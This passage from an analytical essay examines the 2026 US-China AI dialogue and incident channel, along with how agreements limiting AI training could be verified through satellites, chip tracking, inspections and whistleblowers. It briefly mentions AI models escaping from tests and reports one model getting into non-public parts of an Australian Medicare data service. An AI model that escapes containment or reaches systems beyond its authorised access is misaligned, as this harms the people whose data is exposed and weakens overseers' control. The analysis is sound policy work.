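Both governments soon signalled limits to the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). These positions would still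 let the governments warn each other about an accident, but would make it hard to turn the dialogue into joint rules.

### What they left undefined

The fact sheet does not define "incident". The term might cover a model that escapes from a test and is caught within an hour, or only attacks that kill people. A low threshold could hide real warnings among trivial ones, and would require each side to reveal a lot about its models. If the threshold were high, neither side would use the channel until it was nearly too late. Huxiu adds that the governments had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough, and that China did not want the United States to decide alone.

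According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), the two sides still had to define a serious risk and decide which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account run by Chinese state television, so this list probably reflects official thinking. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time for these details in September.

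EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert might even add to the confusion. If Washington warned that an American AI was attacking Chinese networks by accident, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a real attacker would send the same message.

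### Whether anyone has used them

China's Commerce Ministry counts the September talks in New York as the first AI dialogue and says they took place within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

It is less clear whether the November session happened. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit produced a pledge on military decisions, but AsiaOne's account of the summit mentions no separate session. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the session as scheduled for that month. There also seems to be no public report of an alert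 sent through the incident channel. Governments might keep an alert secret, so the channel may have been used, but it may also not have staff yet.

### Who should talk to whom

If Trump and Xi make the decisive choices, their conversations with each other are the most valuable ones. Nobody else can credibly say what either leader intends. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, so changing that expectation can be enough to bring about cooperation. They met three times in 2026, and AsiaOne reports that a fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But neither man can explain what a malfunctioning model is doing, and a summit that takes months to arrange is no use in an emergency.

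If institutions make the key decisions, the agencies need their own line, staffed at all hours by people allowed to answer without asking first. Including AI in the trade talks made discussions of it easier to start, because Bessent and He Lifeng already knew each other. But the trade talks are an odd place for an emergency line. Treasury officials don't test models or watch networks for attacks, so a warning would have to pass through several other offices. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to order a nuclear strike.

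The rivalry view also supports channels between agencies, but implies they would achieve less. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, officials can use them to prevent an accidental war but not to slow the race. They would do best to concentrate on incidents and leave promises of restraint to agreements that each side can check.

If companies make the decisions, their security teams should be able to contact each other directly. These teams are likely to be the first to know that a model has escaped, and may be the only people who know how to stop it. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials wanted to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could get in the way. Distrust is already high.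 On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. An American company that told a Chinese rival about a flaw in its safeguards would also be teaching the rival how to exploit it.

These channels depend on each other. Chinese officials are unlikely to answer a call about AI unless Xi has allowed them to, and they will have little to say unless a company has told them what happened. The same is true in Washington. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare data service, and the Australian government did not find out until September. California's AI safety law gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical incidents to a state office. Unless companies have to tell the federal government within hours, Trump could learn of an incident too late, even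 if he has a direct line to Xi.

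## What the answer means for verifiable agreements

An agreement to limit AI training would be harder to keep than a promise to warn each other, because Trump and Xi would each have to make people at home give something up. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He compared a leader who negotiates abroad to someone playing at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with the people at home whose consent the leader needs, such as legislators, officials and business groups. A deal will fail unless the people at both tables accept it.

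A leader's "win-set", as Putnam called it, is the set of deals that people at home would accept. Two leaders can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so a large win-set makes an agreement more likely. But a small one can help a leader bargain, because the leader can say that the legislature would reject anything less. Xi therefore has a reason to doubt an American president who says that Congress or the companies won't accept a limit, even when the president is telling the truth.

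### Breaking a promise with and without meaning to

Putnam distinguished between voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks an agreement on purpose, and involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot get others at home to carry it out. In June 1979, for example, Jimmy Carter signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but he never got the Senate's consent. Both governments still mostly kept to the limits for years, which was possible because they owned the missiles. The American government does not own the data centres that train frontier models.

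Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, which can deter voluntary defection. Suppose a government gains 3 by cheating unnoticed and loses 6 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is d, cheating is worth 3(1 − d) − 6d, or 3 − 9d, so the government does better to comply once d is above one third.

This calculation changes if a company breaks the rule against its government's wishes. The company keeps the gain of 3, and its government suffers most of the loss. If the company faces no penalty at home, even the certainty of being caught does not deter it. Monitoring is still useful, because it can reveal a breach that the company's government did not know about. Since American companies don't have to report their training runs, a Chinese inspector might find a run that breaks the rule before Washington did, but only American law could then stop the run.

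If a country breaks an agreement, the other side may not be able to tell whether its president planned to cheat or had lost control of a company. The president could blame a disobedient company in either case.

### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose each actor covered by an agreement has a 5 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all n actors comply that year is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 10 percent with 2 actors, 40 percent with 10 and 92 percent with 50.

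If two leaders control everything that happens in their countries, the first figure applies. If the leading developers decide for themselves, there are about ten actors. There could be 50 or more if a company with a few thousand chips can train a dangerous model. To bring the combined risk for 50 actors back down to 10 percent, each actor's chance of breaking the rule would have to be only 0.2 percent.

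Breaches are not independent when one event, such as the discovery of a cheap way to train in secret, tempts many actors at once. Suppose that such an event happens one year in ten, and that each actor's chance of breaking the rule is 32 percent in that year and 2 percent in any other, which still averages 5 percent. With 50 actors, the chance of at least one breach in a year falls from 92 to 67 percent, because most breaches now happen in the same few years. But the chance that ten or more actors break the rule in the same year rises from about 1 in 6,000 to almost 1 in 10, and an agreement that might survive one breach would probably not survive ten.

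Breaches can also spread. A developer that sees a competitor cheat without punishment has less reason to comply.

### What inspectors could check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that the vast majority of proposed verification methods need years of research. They are still hopeful, because inspectors who can walk into a data centre can often do without the missing technology.

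| Method | What it detects | Readiness | Whom it watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power use | Large data centres | Usable now, without consent | States and companies |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Possible now for the main suppliers, but remote location checks need more secure chips | Mostly companies |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are still in place | Possible now, if the state and the owner let inspectors in | Whoever runs the data centre |
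| Checks on computing work | Whether chips are training a large model | Mostly years away | Whoever runs the data centre |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, false declarations and banned research | Possible now, if the law protects those who talk | People inside companies and governments |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Smaller ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Using satellite images, permits and company documents, the research group Epoch AI located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government that searched harder would find more.

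Finding out who owns the chips is easier. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and a secret project could use some of those.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But tracking chips from these suppliers would not cover everything China makes for itself, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

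Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. One solution is to rerun a sample of a data centre's declared computations and see whether the results match. This requires a computing site that both countries trust not to leak secrets, and none exists. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group with fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside can still answer users' questions, but it can't exchange data quickly enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code. The limits would also help against distributed training, in which several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work together as one.

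Inspectors under the 1987 nuclear treaty on land-based missiles measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable way of detecting harm in advance. This is a serious problem for an agreement to build only safe models, but less serious for one that limits compute, because inspectors can count chips.

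Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be heavily involved in future AI projects and that any cheating will have a state's resources behind it. In the United States, though, inspectors would mostly be visiting private property, so an AI agreement would need a law like the one Congress passed in 1998, after the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses.

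### How long a pause could last

Even good monitoring may become inadequate over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Each must be able to detect a secret advance by the other and restart its own development in time.

At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. This is longer than six months because a follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips, and the model assumes compute doubles every six months, so two years into the pause, a country that cheated could catch up in less than six months.

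Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. Gan finds that a voluntary agreement is possible only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling its cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is meant to last five years.

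These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend heavily on assumed costs and benefits. But the mechanism is plausible. The time to respond shrinks because compute keeps growing, so capping the number of new data centres, as the Continuations post proposed, would help preserve that time.

The model has two players and treats each country as one of them, so it covers only defection that a government chooses. If a company cheated, its government would have to stop it before the rival country lost patience and restarted the race. That could be difficult in the United States. The San Francisco ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came almost six months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. In Gan's example, the agreement fails when the time to respond drops below about seven months.

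### What the 2025 draft agreement assumes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how much a strict agreement would have to control. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so companies could no longer train a model at that scale. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these would let people build more capable models with the same number of chips.

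Under the draft agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. Satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a prohibited training run in about a month at typical efficiency. The draft therefore relies on many other sources, including sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and on each country's police and intelligence agencies to find chips within its borders.

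A verifiable agreement would require Trump and Xi to have a great deal of control over their own countries. Xi already has much of that control, although local officials might hide a data centre they had paid for. An American president would need Congress to pass laws on chips, training and research. The research restrictions would be the hardest to enforce, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment, and publishing an algorithm may count as speech.

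The draft also assumes that the two countries can control the rest of the world. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up after a couple of years. It expects the United States and China to attract most other states and to pressure or "sufficiently suppress" the rest. This is believable for now because the two countries have a large share of the world's compute, but it will become less so if better algorithms let other countries reach the same abilities with fewer chips.

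The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team thinks the plan would be technically sufficient today but admits that the political will for it does not exist.

### The Soviet breach of the 1972 convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 followed Richard Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons. It had no inspection system. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it within Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Soviet leadership had approved the programme, so the violation was voluntary defection.

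The evidence was ambiguous for years. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued for Nixon's decision, found this explanation plausible in the 1980s. He later led the team that disproved it by showing that most victims were downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

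It is less clear who was in control by then. Mikhail Gorbachev received a detailed memo about the programme in May 1990, but how much he knew before that is uncertain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, yet the army never let foreign inspectors into its main biological laboratories. Outsiders could not tell whether the Russian government was still hiding something or could not make its generals cooperate.

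The best source on the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program was an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, but he defected 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and an AI agreement could fail within months. Information leaks from American AI companies much faster, as the reports about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models showed. Chinese employees take a greater risk if they talk, so whistleblowers would probably reveal more to Beijing than to Washington.

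### The American exit from the Iran deal in 2018

Verification worked well in Iran but did not save the nuclear agreement. In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that it was complying. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement anyway and began to restore the sanctions. Iran started to exceed the limits a year later, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent.

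Putnam's categories do not quite fit this case. Barack Obama kept the agreement he had made, and his successor deliberately left it. But domestic support for the deal was weak from the beginning. Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty because it would never have won the support of two thirds of the senators. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

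This is strong evidence that a change of leader can decide whether an agreement lasts. Hillary Clinton, who lost to Trump in 2016, had supported the deal and would probably have kept it. Senate consent would have made leaving more awkward but not impossible. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. The Senate had approved both treaties.

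Xi has no term limit, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. After that, anything Trump promises Xi about AI would depend on the next president. A law passed by Congress would last longer than a promise, because a new president could not repeal it alone.

Making an agreement impossible to leave may not work either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will want a plausible way out, since they may soon change their minds about how dangerous AI is, and that a state with too little freedom is more likely to cheat. Requiring notice before a country leaves could help, because the other country would at least know that it needed to respond. It would not know this if the first country had started training in secret.

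### The pledges of 2024 and 2026

In November 2024, Biden and Xi informally pledged to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that they signed an agreement, but both governments only included the pledge in their published accounts of the meeting, with no joint treaty text or means of checking it.

The pledge is nevertheless fairly credible, because neither leader wanted to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order a launch, and the pledge does not require any AI company's agreement. So this is one of the few AI promises that two leaders could largely keep by themselves. Either leader could still rely on an AI's mistaken warning without breaking the pledge.

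The pledge of November 2026 is vaguer. Bessent described it in three ways in one interview quoted by AsiaOne. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A single drone strike is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so it is unclear whether the pledge covers one.

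The Chinese account is different. In Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report mentions neither military decisions nor guardrails, and it attributes the remark to Xi rather than presenting it as something the two men agreed. It does record one agreement, to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, so the omission may be deliberate.

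Trump's "joint guardrails" were only a plan. He said "we're going to do" them, according to jacquesthibs. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports that he had little to show from the trip beyond a joint statement on unity over some issues. A week later, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). By contrast, the two governments' nearly identical texts on the incident channel suggest that officials had negotiated the wording.

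Even a precise rule requiring human involvement in strikes would be very hard to verify. An army could change its software to remove the step at which a person approves a strike, and an inspector who had seen the old version would not know. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day without reading the files would also count as human involvement. Trump and Xi have much less control over these decisions than over a nuclear launch, because thousands of officers make them.

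### What each view implies for an agreement

These pledges needed only the two leaders' consent. Who must consent to an agreement that limits training depends on who makes the key decisions.

| View | Who must sign | What must be checked | What most likely breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide | Trump and Xi | Large data centres and projects under each government's control | A leader who changes his mind, or a successor who disagrees |
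| Companies decide | Both governments and the leading developers in each country | Training and internal use of models inside each company | A company that trains in secret, or a new one that never agreed |
| Institutions decide | The leaders, with Congress passing laws and agencies accepting their duties | Whether officials enforce the rules at home, as well as what the data centres do | A court ruling, an unwilling department or local officials who look away |
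| Rivalry decides | Every state that could catch up | Chips and new data centres, often enough to leave time for a response | A secret advance, or the fear of one |
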